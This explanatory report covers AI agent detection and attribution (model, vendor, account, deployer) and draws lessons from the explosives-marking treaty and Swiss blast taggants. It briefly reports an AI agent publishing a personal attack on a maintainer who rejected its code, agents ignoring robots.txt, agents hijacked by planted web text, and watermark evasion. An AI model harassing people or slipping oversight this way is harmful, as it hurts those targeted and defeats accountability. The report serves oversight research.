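# Detecting that an AI acted and identifying whose AI it was

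## What it means to detect an AI and to attribute its action

AI agents are programs built on an AI model that take actions, such as browsing, buying or running code, with little step-by-step direction. When an agent acts on a website, a bank account or a computer network, the people affected may want to know whether an AI did it and whose AI it was. Detection means establishing that an AI produced an output or performed an action, but not which AI or whose. Attribution means linking the output or action to a particular model, the company that hosts the model, a customer account, the person or organisation running the agent, or a person whom the law holds responsible. Because these are different findings, a claim that an action was attributed means little unless it specifies to what.

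In late December 2025, Angie Chua, who runs a small stationery brand in Palm Springs, California, noticed odd orders from an email address ending in "buyforme.amazon". Many were for goods that her shop no longer sold or had run out of, according to Modern Retail's *Brands are upset that ‘Buy For Me’ is featuring their products* (2026). The orders came from Buy For Me, an AI tool that lets Amazon's customers buy from other companies' websites without leaving Amazon's app. Chua, who had avoided selling on Amazon since founding the brand in 2016, cancelled several of the orders and wrote to Amazon to opt out. Another stationery seller, Sarah Burzio, had a similar flurry of orders around Christmas. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026) reports that she did not mind at first because the orders brought customers, but then people began to complain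 that Amazon's listings did not match the goods.

The email address settled most of this because it named a company that had a mailbox for complaints. Suppose instead that hundreds of orders an hour had come from ordinary webmail addresses, paid for with stolen cards. The shop would need to stop them that night, and it could do so by telling the agent's orders from real customers' orders, without knowing who was behind them. The police would need to identify a person and gather evidence linking that person to the orders, but they could take weeks to do it. A court deciding who pays for the wasted stock would need to know whether the person who started the agent is responsible for what it did, which might depend on the instructions that person gave.

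Investigators of computer intrusions have long used a similar division. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Lin separates attribution to a machine, to the person at the keyboard, and to the party deemed ultimately responsible, and argues that which of these matters depends on what the decision-maker wants to do. With an AI agent, there may be nobody at the keyboard when the harm happens, and several companies and accounts stand between the machine and the responsible party.

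### From the action to a responsible person

Laid out in order, the steps are these.

1. AI or person. Orders arriving faster than anyone can type show that software placed them. Agents built on many different models could have done so, which leaves the model unknown.
2. Model. A habit of style or behaviour may point to a particular model. Several companies may host that model, however, especially if it is an open-weight model, one whose published parameters anyone can download and run. A deployer, meaning the person or organisation that runs an agent, can also run such a model on its own machines, and then there is no hosting company to find.
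3. Vendor, the company that hosts the model and keeps logs of calls to it by account. The right vendor still has to find one session among a great many running at the same time.
4. Account. An account is a billing record. A whole firm may share it, a thief may be using it, or someone may have opened it under a false name. It may also run many agents at once, which is why *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends identifiers fine enough to separate individual running agents as well as models.
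5. Deployer. The deployer may be acting for somebody else, the principal. In Buy For Me, Amazon ran the agent and a shopper wanted the sticker.
6. Legally responsible person. Logs alone do not settle this. Depending on the law and the contracts, the answer might be the deployer, the principal, or an outsider who planted text on a web page that hijacked the agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests that organisations attach accountability to roles in advance, so that it does not depend entirely on finding a single decisive actor afterwards.

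The worst gap in this sequence tends to be in the middle, between the traffic and the account behind it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls this the observability gap and gives the example of a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's service with requests. That company has a record of the traffic but can't link it to an account. The AI vendor has the account and every model call behind the traffic, but can't see what the agent did with the answers, so neither company can match the traffic to the account on its own. The same gap appeared in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face contained the attack, but nothing in the traffic offered a standard way to identify OpenAI as the vendor.

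Investigators can sometimes skip steps. A payment trail can lead to a deployer while the model stays unknown, and Chua's orders identified Amazon but revealed nothing about the model behind the tool. The sequence still helps investigators check what a piece of evidence has established and what somebody has only assumed.

### Knowing one without the other

Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains the Python plotting library Matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a personal attack on him of about 1,100 words. It had identified itself as running on OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for agents, so readers had good reason to think it was an AI, but they had no way to learn whose it was. The deployer came forward in mid-February 2026 but remained anonymous, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that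 defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the deployer had given the agent its own accounts and switched between models from several providers, so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. A search of any single provider's logs would probably have revealed only part of its activity.

Even the finding that an AI wrote the attack remained uncertain. Shambaugh put 75% on the agent having acted on its own, 20% on the deployer having directed or approved the attack, and 5% on a human pretending to be an AI. The evidence for autonomy included a continuous 59-hour stretch of activity and research that appeared too quickly for a person to have done it by hand. As a reason for doubt, Shambaugh cites an estimate from Tsinghua University that 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social site for AI agents, came from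 humans masquerading as bots, though it is unclear how much of that was people prompting real agents. Detectors therefore need to catch humans posing as AIs as well as AIs posing as humans.

Sometimes the vendor is known but the deployer is not. The AI Incident Database's *Small business owners* page lists a 2024 case in which unknown people used OpenAI's API to write customised spam, which a program called AkiraBot posted through small firms' contact forms and chat windows.

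Conversely, a bank may know whose account made a payment but not whether an AI made it. Suppose a customer gives an agent the password to an account and the agent pays the wrong invoice. The bank sees a correct login and a payment, so it knows which customer to contact but cannot tell whether the customer or the agent paid. The companion report on agents in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which grew out of a May 2026 meeting of researchers, companies and government bodies, describes a remedy from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity. Instead of acting as if they were the user, agents would carry credentials showing that they act on the user's behalf and what the user permits, and would stay recognisable as agents throughout. The bank could then tell that an agent made the payment and which customer it acted for.

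### Before the action and after it

A shop that checks visitors on arrival wants to admit them, refuse them or limit what they can do. Once something has gone wrong, the aims are to stop it, repair the damage and perhaps punish someone. The Singapore companion report lists uses of agent identifiers in both situations: letting a counterparty verify whom it is dealing with, attributing actions afterwards, and supporting intervention when a system malfunctions.

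The timing changes what is feasible. A service deciding whether to admit a visitor has only moments, and it must collect the information it needs from every visitor, including the great majority who do no harm. An investigation concerns a handful of incidents and can draw on payment records and legal process. Chocron and colleagues accept that existing methods are good enough for individual incidents, but they worry about volume because each incident needs its own investigation across several organisations.

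Online, both detection and attribution may be needed before or after an AI acts. A shop may insist on knowing whose agent it is dealing with before a sale, and a court may need to establish months later that a machine wrote a letter. The split is clearer with explosives, where one additive can help dogs find a bomb before it goes off and another can show afterwards where it was made. Stopping an agent in mid-action requires quickly linking it to someone with the power to intervene. Attribution to an account is often enough for this. A vendor that finds the account can warn its holder, slow the agent down or cut it off before anyone has established the holder's legal name.

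In *Untangling Attribution*, Clark and Landau (2011) concluded that it would be a mistake to redesign the internet so that every packet of data was linked to a person, even though the aim was to make later investigations trivial. The most serious cyber threat to US national security was then the theft of data by other jurisdictions, and such attacks can pass through several machines and countries. The name attached to the last packet might belong to the owner of a hijacked computer. The argument seems to apply to AI agents too. An agent that follows a malicious instruction from a web page still presents the valid credentials of its deployer, who never wanted it to do so.

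### Marks and traces

Evidence for either finding comes from marks that a cooperating maker adds, or from unintentional traces that an observer uses to infer the answer. The Second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of a mark, in which a developer trains a model to reply with its name and version when someone asks "Who are you?". Developers can also place a watermark, a hidden or statistical signal, in a model's output, or a pattern in the parameters of an open-weight model. Without a mark, researchers look for signs that one model began as a modified copy of another, or train classifiers to tell machine-written text from human writing.

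Marks and traces fail in different ways. A mark works only if the maker adds it and nobody removes or forges it. Its absence proves very little, because the item may be human work or the output of a model whose maker never took part. Traces don't require the maker's cooperation, but the observer has to estimate the error rate, and an estimate made on last year's models may not hold for this year's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that changes to a model can defeat some identifying marks, edits to content can remove or forge watermarks, and classifiers may be unreliable and vary in performance between kinds of media. Casper and Mindermann (2026), lead writers of the Singapore Consensus, answer that forensic fingerprinting can also be circumvented and is still useful. That seems right for an investigator who has other evidence to consider alongside a match, but it is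 less reassuring for a website that has no other evidence.

Credentials for agents are also marks, and they have developed quickly. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that frameworks for agent identity "remain in early stages of development" and that it was too soon to say whether they would work at scale. By July 2026, Casper and Mindermann were reporting that agent infrastructure was converging most strongly around attribution, increasingly through credentials specific to each agent. According to the companion report, cloud companies including Google and Alibaba now offer agent identity as a product. Casper and Mindermann call compliance uneven, and note that some popular agent systems ignore robots.txt, the file in which a website states what automated visitors may do. Websites will have to keep guessing from traces as long as some agents carry no credentials.

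### What a flag is worth

A detector that seems accurate can still be wrong about most of the visits it flags when few of them are by agents. Suppose a site receives 10,000 visits, 100 by agents and 9,900 by people. Its detector catches 95% of the agent visits and wrongly flags 2% of the human ones (its false-positive rate). It therefore flags 95 visits by agents and 198 by people, so only about a third of the 293 flags are correct.

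In general, if $p$ is the share of visits made by agents, $s$ the share of agents that the detector catches and $f$ the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}.$$

When $p = 0.01$, people so outnumber agents that the detector's small false-positive rate produces more false flags than correct ones. If half the visits came from agents, about 98% of the same detector's flags would be correct. At the original 1%, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1%, a twentieth of the one assumed, for nine in ten flags to be correct.

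The site's response to a flag determines whether being right a third of the time is good enough. A short extra check takes a few seconds from each of the 198 people wrongly flagged, while refusing service turns away two customers for every agent stopped. If a second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, about 90 agents and 4 people would still be flagged after both. But people who set off one detector, perhaps because they use privacy software or a screen reader, may well set off the next, and then most of the improvement disappears.

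Attribution has the same problem on a larger scale. If a vendor searches a million sessions for the one behind an incident, using a test that wrongly matches one session in 10,000, it should expect about a hundred false matches alongside the true one.

### Requirements, privacy and evasion

Three measures let us compare schemes as different as a chemical in an explosive and a national register of agents. The first is technical requirements, which are who has to add, keep or hand over what, and how many of them must take part before the scheme works. For example, a shop can install a detector on its own, but tracing an order to an account requires a vendor that keeps logs and will search them.

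The loss of privacy depends on how much a scheme reveals, about whom, and to whom. A scheme can show that a visitor is an agent without revealing anyone's name, but attributing the agent's actions to a deployer requires a record that somebody can open. Bengio and colleagues warn that overly broad tracking of models could turn into surveillance of legitimate research and ordinary users. Some designs reduce this risk with an escrowed identity, which stays hidden in ordinary dealings but can be recovered by an authority under set conditions. The loss of privacy then depends heavily on who the authority is and what the conditions are.

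The remaining measure, evasion incentives, is what people gain by avoiding the scheme. Amazon has said that outside shopping agents should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions", and GeekWire reported that it sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 to stop its agent from making purchases on Amazon's marketplace. Shops can easily refuse agents that operate openly, and where they do, an honest deployer loses sales to one that passes its agent off as a person. Where declaring an agent brings quicker service, deployers have a reason to declare. A deployer planning a crime has a stronger motive to hide than deployers of shopping agents do, and can run an open-weight model on its own hardware, where no vendor keeps a log.

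## Plastic explosives marked for detection only

Since 1998, a treaty has required the makers of plastic explosives to mix in a chemical that gives off a detectable vapour. If a dog or an instrument detects the vapour in someone's luggage, the bag probably holds explosive or has been near some. Nobody can tell from the vapour who made the explosive, who bought it or who packed the bag, so the treaty allows detection but not attribution.

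### From Lockerbie to Montreal

On 21 December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing all 259 people on board and 11 on the ground. The bomb was made of plastic explosive and hidden in a portable radio cassette player. Plastic explosives are putty-like mixtures of a powerful explosive and a binder. People can safely handle them and mould them by hand, and they have so little smell that the equipment of the 1980s could hardly detect them. Forensic scientists later identified the Lockerbie explosive as Semtex, a Czechoslovak product. Investigators could therefore learn something about a bomb's origin after it exploded, but airports lacked a reliable way to find it beforehand.

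Piera Valdés (2025), in *Preliminary Report of the Rapporteur of the Legal Committee*, describes how quickly the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, responded. Its committee on attacks against aviation met within three weeks. In March 1989 a new group of explosives specialists first met and concluded that an additive could make plastic explosives detectable. Later that year a similar bomb destroyed UTA flight 772 over the Sahara. The United Kingdom, where the wreckage of flight 103 had fallen, and Czechoslovakia, where the Semtex was made, jointly proposed a treaty. Delegates in Montreal adopted the Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives on 1 March 1991, and 41 states signed it that day. The process took a little over two years, while most treaties take five to ten.

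The treaty stayed narrow because it was negotiated in a hurry. Several delegations wanted it to cover other explosives too, and some wanted it to include ways of identifying manufacturers. The Soviet Union, the United States, France, China and Japan were among those that opposed a wider scope. They argued that the specialists had tested only plastic and sheet explosives, and that a treaty limited to these would be ratified sooner. These arguments are mostly about which explosives to cover, so they are weak evidence that delegates considered attribution and rejected it as too intrusive or too costly. Delegates also rejected a proposal to create new international crimes, such as failing to take the required measures, and agreed instead on a set of duties for governments.

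### What governments have to do

ICAO's *Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives for the Purpose of Detection* (1991) covers explosives that contain a binder, can be moulded or bent at room temperature, and have a main ingredient with a vapour pressure below 10⁻⁴ pascals at 25 °C. Vapour pressure measures how readily a substance evaporates, so the last criterion selects explosives that are hard to detect by smell.

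Each party to the treaty must prevent the manufacture of unmarked plastic explosives on its territory and stop them from crossing its borders. Once the treaty takes effect for a country, civilian holders have three years to destroy, use up, mark or disable their existing unmarked stocks, while the armed forces and the police have fifteen. In the meantime, the government must strictly control who holds these stocks. It must also destroy, as soon as possible, any unmarked explosives it discovers that don't belong to a declared or exempt stock.

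The treaty exempts limited quantities of unmarked explosive that laboratories and trainers keep for research, forensic work, and testing detectors or teaching people to use them. Under a larger exemption, armed forces may keep unmarked explosive that they had already built into shells, mines or missiles, and factories could go on building it into new ones for three years. Military and police authorities may also send their old stocks abroad if the purpose is consistent with the treaty.

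The convention needed 35 ratifications, at least five of them from states that make plastic explosives. Going by the dates in ICAO's status list, *Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives for the Purpose of Detection*, Ghana's was the thirty-fifth, in April 1998. The treaty entered into force on 21 June 1998.

A technical annex lists the permitted marking chemicals and the minimum share of each. It originally listed four, and the parties have changed it twice. In March 2002 they removed ortho-mononitrotoluene. *Containing the Threat from Illegal Bombings* (1998), by a National Research Council expert committee advising the US government, had reported that this chemical had a distinct odour and gave explosives workers acute headaches, and that specialists expected it to cause more false alarms. In December 2005 the parties raised the minimum for 2,3-dimethyl-2,3-dinitrobutane (DMNB)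 from 0.1% to 1% of the explosive's mass. The annex is fairly easy to change because an amendment passes unless five or more parties object within 90 days.

The treaty had 156 parties in September 2025, according to Piera Valdés. Iran acceded on 30 June 2026, which would bring the total to 157. ICAO's *Chronological List of Ratifications and Other Depositary Activities* (2026) shows no other new party between January and July. Israel and Pakistan signed in 1991 but had not ratified when ICAO drew up its list of parties, and China had accepted the treaty only for Hong Kong.

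The treaty took effect for Iran on 29 August 2026, and the Iranian military has 15 years, until August 2041, to get rid of its loose unmarked stocks. Iran declared itself a producer and, according to ICAO's *Status of the Islamic Republic of Iran*, also declared that sanctions leave it without DMNB and ethylene glycol dinitrate (EGDN), two of the three chemicals still on the list. That leaves para-mononitrotoluene, which has a distinct odour and causes headaches.

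### How the marker works

C-4, the US military's plastic explosive, is 91% RDX by weight, and RDX barely evaporates. Its vapour pressure at 25 °C is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ torr, while normal air pressure is 760 torr. Even air saturated with RDX would therefore contain only about two molecules of it per trillion molecules of air. The National Research Council's committee considered it essentially impossible for commercial vapour detectors to find hidden C-4 by its RDX.

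DMNB has a vapour pressure of 2.07 × 10⁻³ torr, roughly 1.5 million times higher. In the same box, nearly three molecules per million would be DMNB. The air around a real suitcase contains far less, but a vapour detector needs only picograms (trillionths of a gram) to detect the marker, and its operator then infers that the explosive is present.

In the late 1970s, scientists noticed that many explosives were contaminated with EGDN, probably from the factory or storage, and that detectors found these explosives easily. This led ICAO's specialists to look for a compound that manufacturers could add on purpose to produce the same effect. They assessed about 20 to 30 compounds for detectability, lifetime, toxicity, price and effect on the explosive. They chose four, and judged DMNB the best of these on every criterion except price.

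DMNB's great advantage is that it has no known industrial use, so it is seldom present for innocent reasons. By contrast, about one air traveller in 400 carries innocent traces of explosive, according to tests that the National Research Council cites, perhaps from work or from nitroglycerine taken for a heart condition. At an airport with 100,000 passengers a day, about 250 would set off a sufficiently sensitive explosives detector. A detector for DMNB should produce far fewer false alarms, although a soldier who had been handling marked C-4 might still cause one.

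Researchers tested the marker, DMNB, by hiding small quantities of marked C-4 in suitcases, one packed with 11 pounds of bedsheets. A portable, low-cost detector readily picked up the DMNB when they collected the air with a suitable device. In other trials, commercial detectors picked up the markers in plastic explosives but not the explosives' own non-volatile ingredients under the same conditions. Some detectors that were very good at finding traces of explosive were less sensitive to the markers, and the committee urged their makers to adjust them. Dogs can search for explosives by the scent of any characteristic ingredient, so they can search for marked C-4 too.

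A marker that evaporates must also last as long as the explosive does. Researchers predicted that DMNB would last more than 20 years in a one-inch block of C-4 kept at 30 °C, even with the top uncovered. In wrapped blocks that spent three years in a military store, the concentration fell by about a fifth at the corners during the first five months and then held steady. Thin sheets lose the marker faster and need more of it to begin with, which may help explain the tenfold increase of 2005. DMNB had no measurable effect on C-4's performance at 1%, the level the United States was already using in the 1990s.

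### One short list for every maker

A detector has to be set up to recognise particular substances. If every factory chose its own marker, airports all over the world would have to adjust their machines for each new marker, and a machine without the update would not detect the explosive. With a short common list of markers, an inspector in Nairobi can find a block from any factory that follows the treaty, even one the inspector has never heard of.

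The common list is also why nobody can trace an explosive by its marker. Two factories on different continents can use DMNB at the same concentration, and a factory's January output smells the same as its June output. The choice of chemical might occasionally narrow the possible sources. The Czech makers of Semtex, for instance, used EGDN from 1991 until 1995, when they stopped because ventilation could not bring its level in the factory's air down to the permitted limit. But this only hints at the product and when it was made, and does not identify the buyer. The annex even counts an explosive as marked if its ordinary recipe contains enough of a listed chemical, without any deliberate marking.

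The marker is of no use after an explosion. Chemists could not distinguish the detonation products of marked and unmarked C-4. Tracing a bomb from its debris requires a coded additive designed to survive the blast, which the National Academies' *Taggant Types and Previous Uses* calls an identification taggant.

The traveller therefore loses little privacy. A positive result shows only that a bag may hold explosive. It can be linked to a person only because someone is holding the bag, which is nearly always the case at an airport.

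### Why governments could agree

Piera Valdés mostly credits political pressure after the two bombings and the decision to keep the scope narrow. The UN Secretary-General opened the Montreal conference in person, the only time a Secretary-General has attended an ICAO conference of this kind. The technical work also helped, because it was well advanced when the delegates met and concerned exactly the explosives they were writing about.

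The chosen markers suited existing detectors. US research between 1965 and 1980 had favoured more volatile chemicals, which needed tiny capsules to stop them from evaporating too soon. ICAO's specialists avoided this complication by choosing chemicals that could be mixed directly into the explosive. A rival idea was to add a minute quantity of radioactive cobalt. The committee found it promising, and noted that a banana is three times as radioactive, pound for pound, as the marked explosive would be. But cobalt would have required a new kind of detector, and the one tried on detonators took about a minute per item, when a practical detector would have to take six seconds or less.

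Marking plastic explosives was also cheap. The United States spent about $6.1 million developing the ability to mark C-4 with DMNB, and the marker then added about 40 cents per pound to an explosive that cost between $11 and $20 per pound. Ordinary commercial explosives are much cheaper. Americans were using more than 5 billion pounds of them a year, most of it at 10 to 15 cents a pound, and even a 0.1% dose of DMNB would have raised the price of the cheapest by about a fifth. The committee advised against marking them. The marker is informative because it is rare, and the committee also worried that so much DMNB in the environment would contaminate other things and cause false alarms.

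Other features of the scheme probably helped, though this is inferred from its design, not from anything the negotiators are on record as saying. Only 25 of the 156 parties on ICAO's list had declared themselves producers, so a modest number of governments could bring much of the world's legal production under the rules. The scheme also needed no central register. Factories add the chemical before selling the explosive, and no one has to record which block went to which customer, so governments didn't have to argue about who could read the records. Following the rules cost a factory little money and revealed no commercial secrets, so it had little reason to evade them.

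Lastly, airports already had checkpoints, and a vapour marker is useful only where a dog or an instrument comes close enough to sample the air. By 1991 airlines and governments were screening passengers and bags, so they could add the new test to a process that people had accepted. A state worried mainly about bombs in streets would have had far less reason to pay for marked explosives.

### When the detector finds nothing

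The committee's main objection to relying on markers is that unmarked explosives will always exist. These include military stocks from before the treaty, stolen commercial explosives, supplies from states that never joined, and home-made mixtures. Marking covers only explosives made in factories whose governments enforce the rules. The committee therefore concluded that a missing marker can never prove a package safe. Police must still treat a suspicious package as a threat even if the detector finds nothing.

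A little arithmetic shows how weak a negative result can be. Let $p$ be the chance that a suspicious package contains a bomb, $m$ the share of bombs made with marked explosive, and $s$ the share of marked bombs that the detector catches. If the detector finds nothing, and false alarms are rare enough to ignore, the chance that the package contains a bomb is still

$$\frac{p(1-ms)}{1-pms}.$$

Suppose that one suspicious package in ten is a bomb and that the detector catches 95% of marked bombs. If every bomb were marked, a negative result would cut the risk from 10% to about half a percent. If only a fifth were marked, the risk would fall only to about 8%, and the package would still be too dangerous to pick up. Improving the detector would hardly help, because most of the remaining risk comes from unmarked bombs. The same reasoning applies to a watermark that only some AI developers use.

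The second limit is that most bombings in the United States, as the National Research Council observed, happen where there is no security and nobody is looking for a bomb. A marker cannot help on a doorstep or in a car park if no dog or detector goes there. The committee identified three situations in which detection would be valuable, each needing different equipment: a suspicious package that somebody has already noticed, a checkpoint, and a vehicle bomb on its way to a target. A police officer called to a package needs something light and affordable, while an airport can tolerate a large and costly machine if it works fast. In the 1990s airports had most of the machines, and local police, who usually arrived first, had very few.

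For these reasons the committee preferred to detect explosives directly where feasible, without relying on the maker to have added a marker. It wanted public money to go mainly to direct detection. It still supported marking plastic explosives, because they were so hard to find by other means, and regarded the two approaches as complementary. A screener has two chances to detect marked C-4 in a bag, from traces of the explosive and from the marker.

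### The record since 1998

Airport screening has since moved in the direction that the committee recommended. The expert commission that the treaty set up to update its list of chemicals has acknowledged that airport detection systems now rely only partly on the markers. Attackers also increasingly make their own explosives outside the legal supply chain. The commission has proposed no substantive change to the list since 2005, and by 2020 it had not met for a decade.

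It is hard to tell how well governments apply the treaty. Piera Valdés points out that ICAO has no power to inspect factories or check that stocks are gone, whereas the body that oversees the chemical weapons ban can send inspectors. ICAO's last comprehensive figures on national laws date from 2000, when only about 50 states, roughly a quarter of its members, had passed laws to implement its aviation security treaties. The commission later proposed a survey of how far the parties had applied this treaty and how well their screening detected unmarked explosives, but the answers were too poor to support any conclusion.

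Piera Valdés nevertheless judges that the treaty substantially reduced unmarked stocks and closed a serious gap in aviation security. The reduction is plausible, since most states that make plastic explosives have joined and the fifteen-year military deadline has passed for the states that joined early. It is unclear whether the treaty has prevented an attack. No documented case has come to light of a detector finding a bomb by its marker, or of marking leading a bomber to give up. This is only weak evidence that marking has failed, because a bomber who gives up for lack of unmarked Semtex leaves no record. A fall in aircraft bombings would not show that marking worked either, because governments tightened airport security in many other ways after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

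## Commercial explosives with coded tags

After a bombing, police want to know whose explosive it was, and a vapour marker can't help them find out. In the 1970s the American company 3M developed an additive for this purpose, a tiny plastic particle that can survive the blast and has layers of colour that form a code. Switzerland has required such identification taggants, or tags, in most blasting explosives since 1980. The United States tested them and argued about them for two decades, then decided not to require them. Investigators can use a tag to identify the factory that made an explosive and the period when it was made. Tracing the explosive to a shop or a person depends on sales records.

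### A code in coloured layers

The particle is an irregular chip of hard plastic, about 0.4 millimetres across and 0.12 millimetres thick. *Taggant Research Review*, a 1980 chapter by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress on technology, describes a version with eight layers. The order of the colours is the code. If there are $k$ colours and neighbouring layers must differ, $n$ layers allow

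$$k(k-1)^{n-1}$$

codes. Eight colours in eight layers, for example, would give about 6.6 million. OTA put the usable number for the 3M particle at about 6 million, after ruling out neighbouring colours that are hard to tell apart.

One face of each chip glows under ultraviolet light, and the other contains iron powder. An investigator can therefore spot the chips with a lamp, pull them out of the debris with a magnet and read the colours through a low-power microscope.

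The National Research Council's *Summary of European Site Visit* (1998) describes how the Swiss forensic laboratory in Zurich recovers tags after an explosion. Its staff vacuum the middle of the crater, because the drop in pressure after a blast sucks light debris back into it. They sieve the debris, separate out the magnetic material and put it in a dense salt solution, in which the tags float. Many tags crack in the explosion, but usually across the layers, so a fragment still has the whole sequence of layers.

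Swiss factories add tags at 0.025% of the weight of most explosives, or about 165 tags in a 100-gram charge. The laboratory tests new batches by setting off a charge of this size above a plastic sheet, and at least ten tags must land near the centre. Tags are harder to recover from large bombs outdoors. In May 1998 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF), which then enforced US explosives law, took part in a test in Israel with a one-ton truck bomb. The bomb used ANFO, a mixture of ammonium nitrate and fuel oil, and contained a pound of tags. High winds delayed the search until the next day, and ATF reported that searchers found nine readable tags in about 50 pounds of debris. Nine tags are enough to read a code, but the Swiss laboratory requires ten before it accepts that a bomb contained tagged explosive.

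### From the code to a buyer

To trace a tag, investigators match its colours to a manufacturer and a production period. They then ask the manufacturer which distributors bought explosives from that period, and ask those distributors who their customers were. At best this produces a list of the last legal purchasers. The bomber may be on that list, or may have stolen the explosive from someone on it.

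The number of possible buyers a tag identifies depends on how often the factory changes its code. If three customers bought explosives made during one shift, a code for that shift narrows the search to those three. A Swiss code can cover more than 50 products sold to as many as 300 distributors and users. Swiss sellers also do not record which production period a customer's explosive came from, and small users do not have to keep records. Swiss officials told ATF that they could always trace tags to the manufacturer and the production period, but not always to the distributor or the last legal buyer.

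Since 1971, American manufacturers of high explosives have had to print the place, date and shift of manufacture on each cartridge or bag and keep sales records by that code. ATF used these markings in 240 traces in 1995. They are most useful when police find a bomb before it explodes, since the blast usually destroys the packaging. A tag inside the explosive could carry the same code through the blast.

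A tag in gunpowder would rarely have led investigators to a person. The National Research Council's *Identification* (1998), part of a study of black and smokeless powders, found that a can could not be traced after it left the company that packed it. No federal rule covered retail sales of smokeless powder, or of black powder in quantities under 50 pounds. A tag would have identified the product, which forensic laboratories could already do in most smokeless-powder cases.

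Some uses of tags don't require sales records. Police can compare tags from two bombings, or look for tags on a suspect's clothes or in their car. The Swiss police value tags mainly for connecting bombings by the same person and for identifying stolen explosives.

### The Swiss programme

Switzerland passed its explosives law after terrorist attacks in the 1960s and 1970s and amid criticism that its explosives were too easy to obtain. Tags were a small part of the law. Buyers also had to take a course, pass an examination and get a licence, and everyone had to lock explosives away. The storage rule cut the number of retailers from at least 200 to fewer than 50. Military explosives, gunpowder for shooting and explosives mixed at the blasting site do not need tags.

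At first each manufacturer had to give every product and batch its own code, but factories often ended up with two different tags in one product. The government dropped batch coding after two years. Each manufacturer now uses one code for everything it makes and changes it every six months or after 150 tons, according to the National Research Council's *Taggants for Preblast and Postblast Identification of Explosives* (1998). ATF gives the limit as 300 metric tons for Swiss products and 150 for each imported consignment. Some old tags still get into new explosives, and the laboratory accepts up to one old tag for every ten new ones.

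Switzerland had millions of codes available and only three manufacturers of high explosives, but it had difficulty keeping batches of sticky or powdery material separate on shared machinery. ATF expected this problem to be worse in the United States, where factories ran continuously and made hundreds of times as much explosive.

The simpler scheme has lasted, and by the late 1990s the Swiss had put the particles into more than 50,000 tons of explosives, according to the National Research Council's *Summary of Presentations and Materials from Marker and Taggant Vendors*. ATF found no report of an accident caused by them. Microtrace, which took over 3M's design, states in *Marking substance for use in explosives* that the Swiss laboratory has relied on the particles for over 30 years.

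### What the Swiss solve rates show

Between 1984 and 1994, Swiss forensic scientists found tags at 63 of 254 bombings. Police solved 28 of those 63 cases (44%) and 31 of the other 191 (16%). Swiss officials told ATF that the tags were not necessarily the reason for the higher rate.

Tagged explosives come from the legal trade. Anyone who uses them has either signed for them or stolen them from a store whose owner must report the theft, so police have leads even without a tag. Many of the other bombs contained fireworks, home-made mixtures or shooting powder, which a customer could buy without showing identification. Their targets were often mailboxes and phone booths, and police probably spend less time investigating that damage than the theft of a case of dynamite.

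The type of crime may explain much of the gap in solve rates. Police appear to have solved 31 of 71 safe-breakings (44%) but only 23 of 187 other bombings (12%), although the National Research Council's figures are not quite consistent. If safe-breakers mostly used commercial dynamite, which seems likely, the cases with tags would have had a high solve rate anyway.

The count of cases without tags also depends on how thorough the search was. The laboratory does not always try to recover tags, and when it finds fewer than ten, it assumes the explosive had none. A hastily investigated bombing is therefore more likely both to be counted as untagged and to stay unsolved.

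Swiss officials estimated in 1996 that tags had been part of the evidence in about 15 prosecutions since 1980. Even if all 15 fell between 1984 and 1994, they would be only about half of the 28 solved cases. A fairer test would compare solve rates for dynamite bombings with and without tags. Only 10 of the 31 recorded uses of dynamite from 1989 to 1994 involved tags, so there were enough of both to begin a comparison, but the published figures do not give separate solve rates.

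It is just as hard to say whether tags deterred anyone. Prominent bombings in Switzerland stopped after the law took effect, and Swiss officials believe the law as a whole was a strong deterrent. But the law introduced licences, locks and tags together, while terrorism was declining in neighbouring countries for political reasons.

### The American pilot and the research ban

From 1977 to 1979, ATF sponsored a trial in which four American manufacturers added tags made by 3M to dynamite and similar explosives. The National Academies' *History of Taggant Research and Use* puts the quantity of tagged explosives at 6.4 million pounds, and ATF's *Progress Report* puts it at about 7.5 million.

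By chance, a 1979 truck bombing in Baltimore, which killed the driver, involved explosive from the trial. ATF identified a suspect, traced the tags and found that he had bought the same type of explosive from a dealer in Charleston, West Virginia. He received a 30-year sentence. The federal prosecutor wrote that the case "succeeded largely because of the discovery of taggants at the crime scene", although the National Research Council noted in 1998 that people were still debating how much the tags had mattered. Investigators used the tags together with a dealer's records, and police had found the suspect by investigating.

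In July 1979 an explosion hit the Goex explosives plant in Arkansas. Goex blamed tags in material that it was reprocessing, but nobody established that tags had caused the explosion or were present. Laboratory tests had also found that the tags reacted with one smokeless powder and one booster, an explosive used to set off a larger charge. These tests used high temperatures and far more tag material than a factory would add. ATF's contractor argued that failing such extreme tests did not demonstrate a hazard. The manufacturers wanted proof of safety first and withdrew from the trial. Their caution was reasonable because a mixing error can concentrate an additive, and some boosters are stored for decades, long enough for a slow reaction to matter.

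OTA's *Taggants in Explosives* (1980) reviewed the trial for a Senate committee that was considering a mandate. It concluded that tags would help investigators in most significant bombings that used commercial explosives, provided that further testing settled the safety questions. A programme to tag everything except ANFO and similar blasting agents, with a new code for each shift, would cost about $25 million a year.

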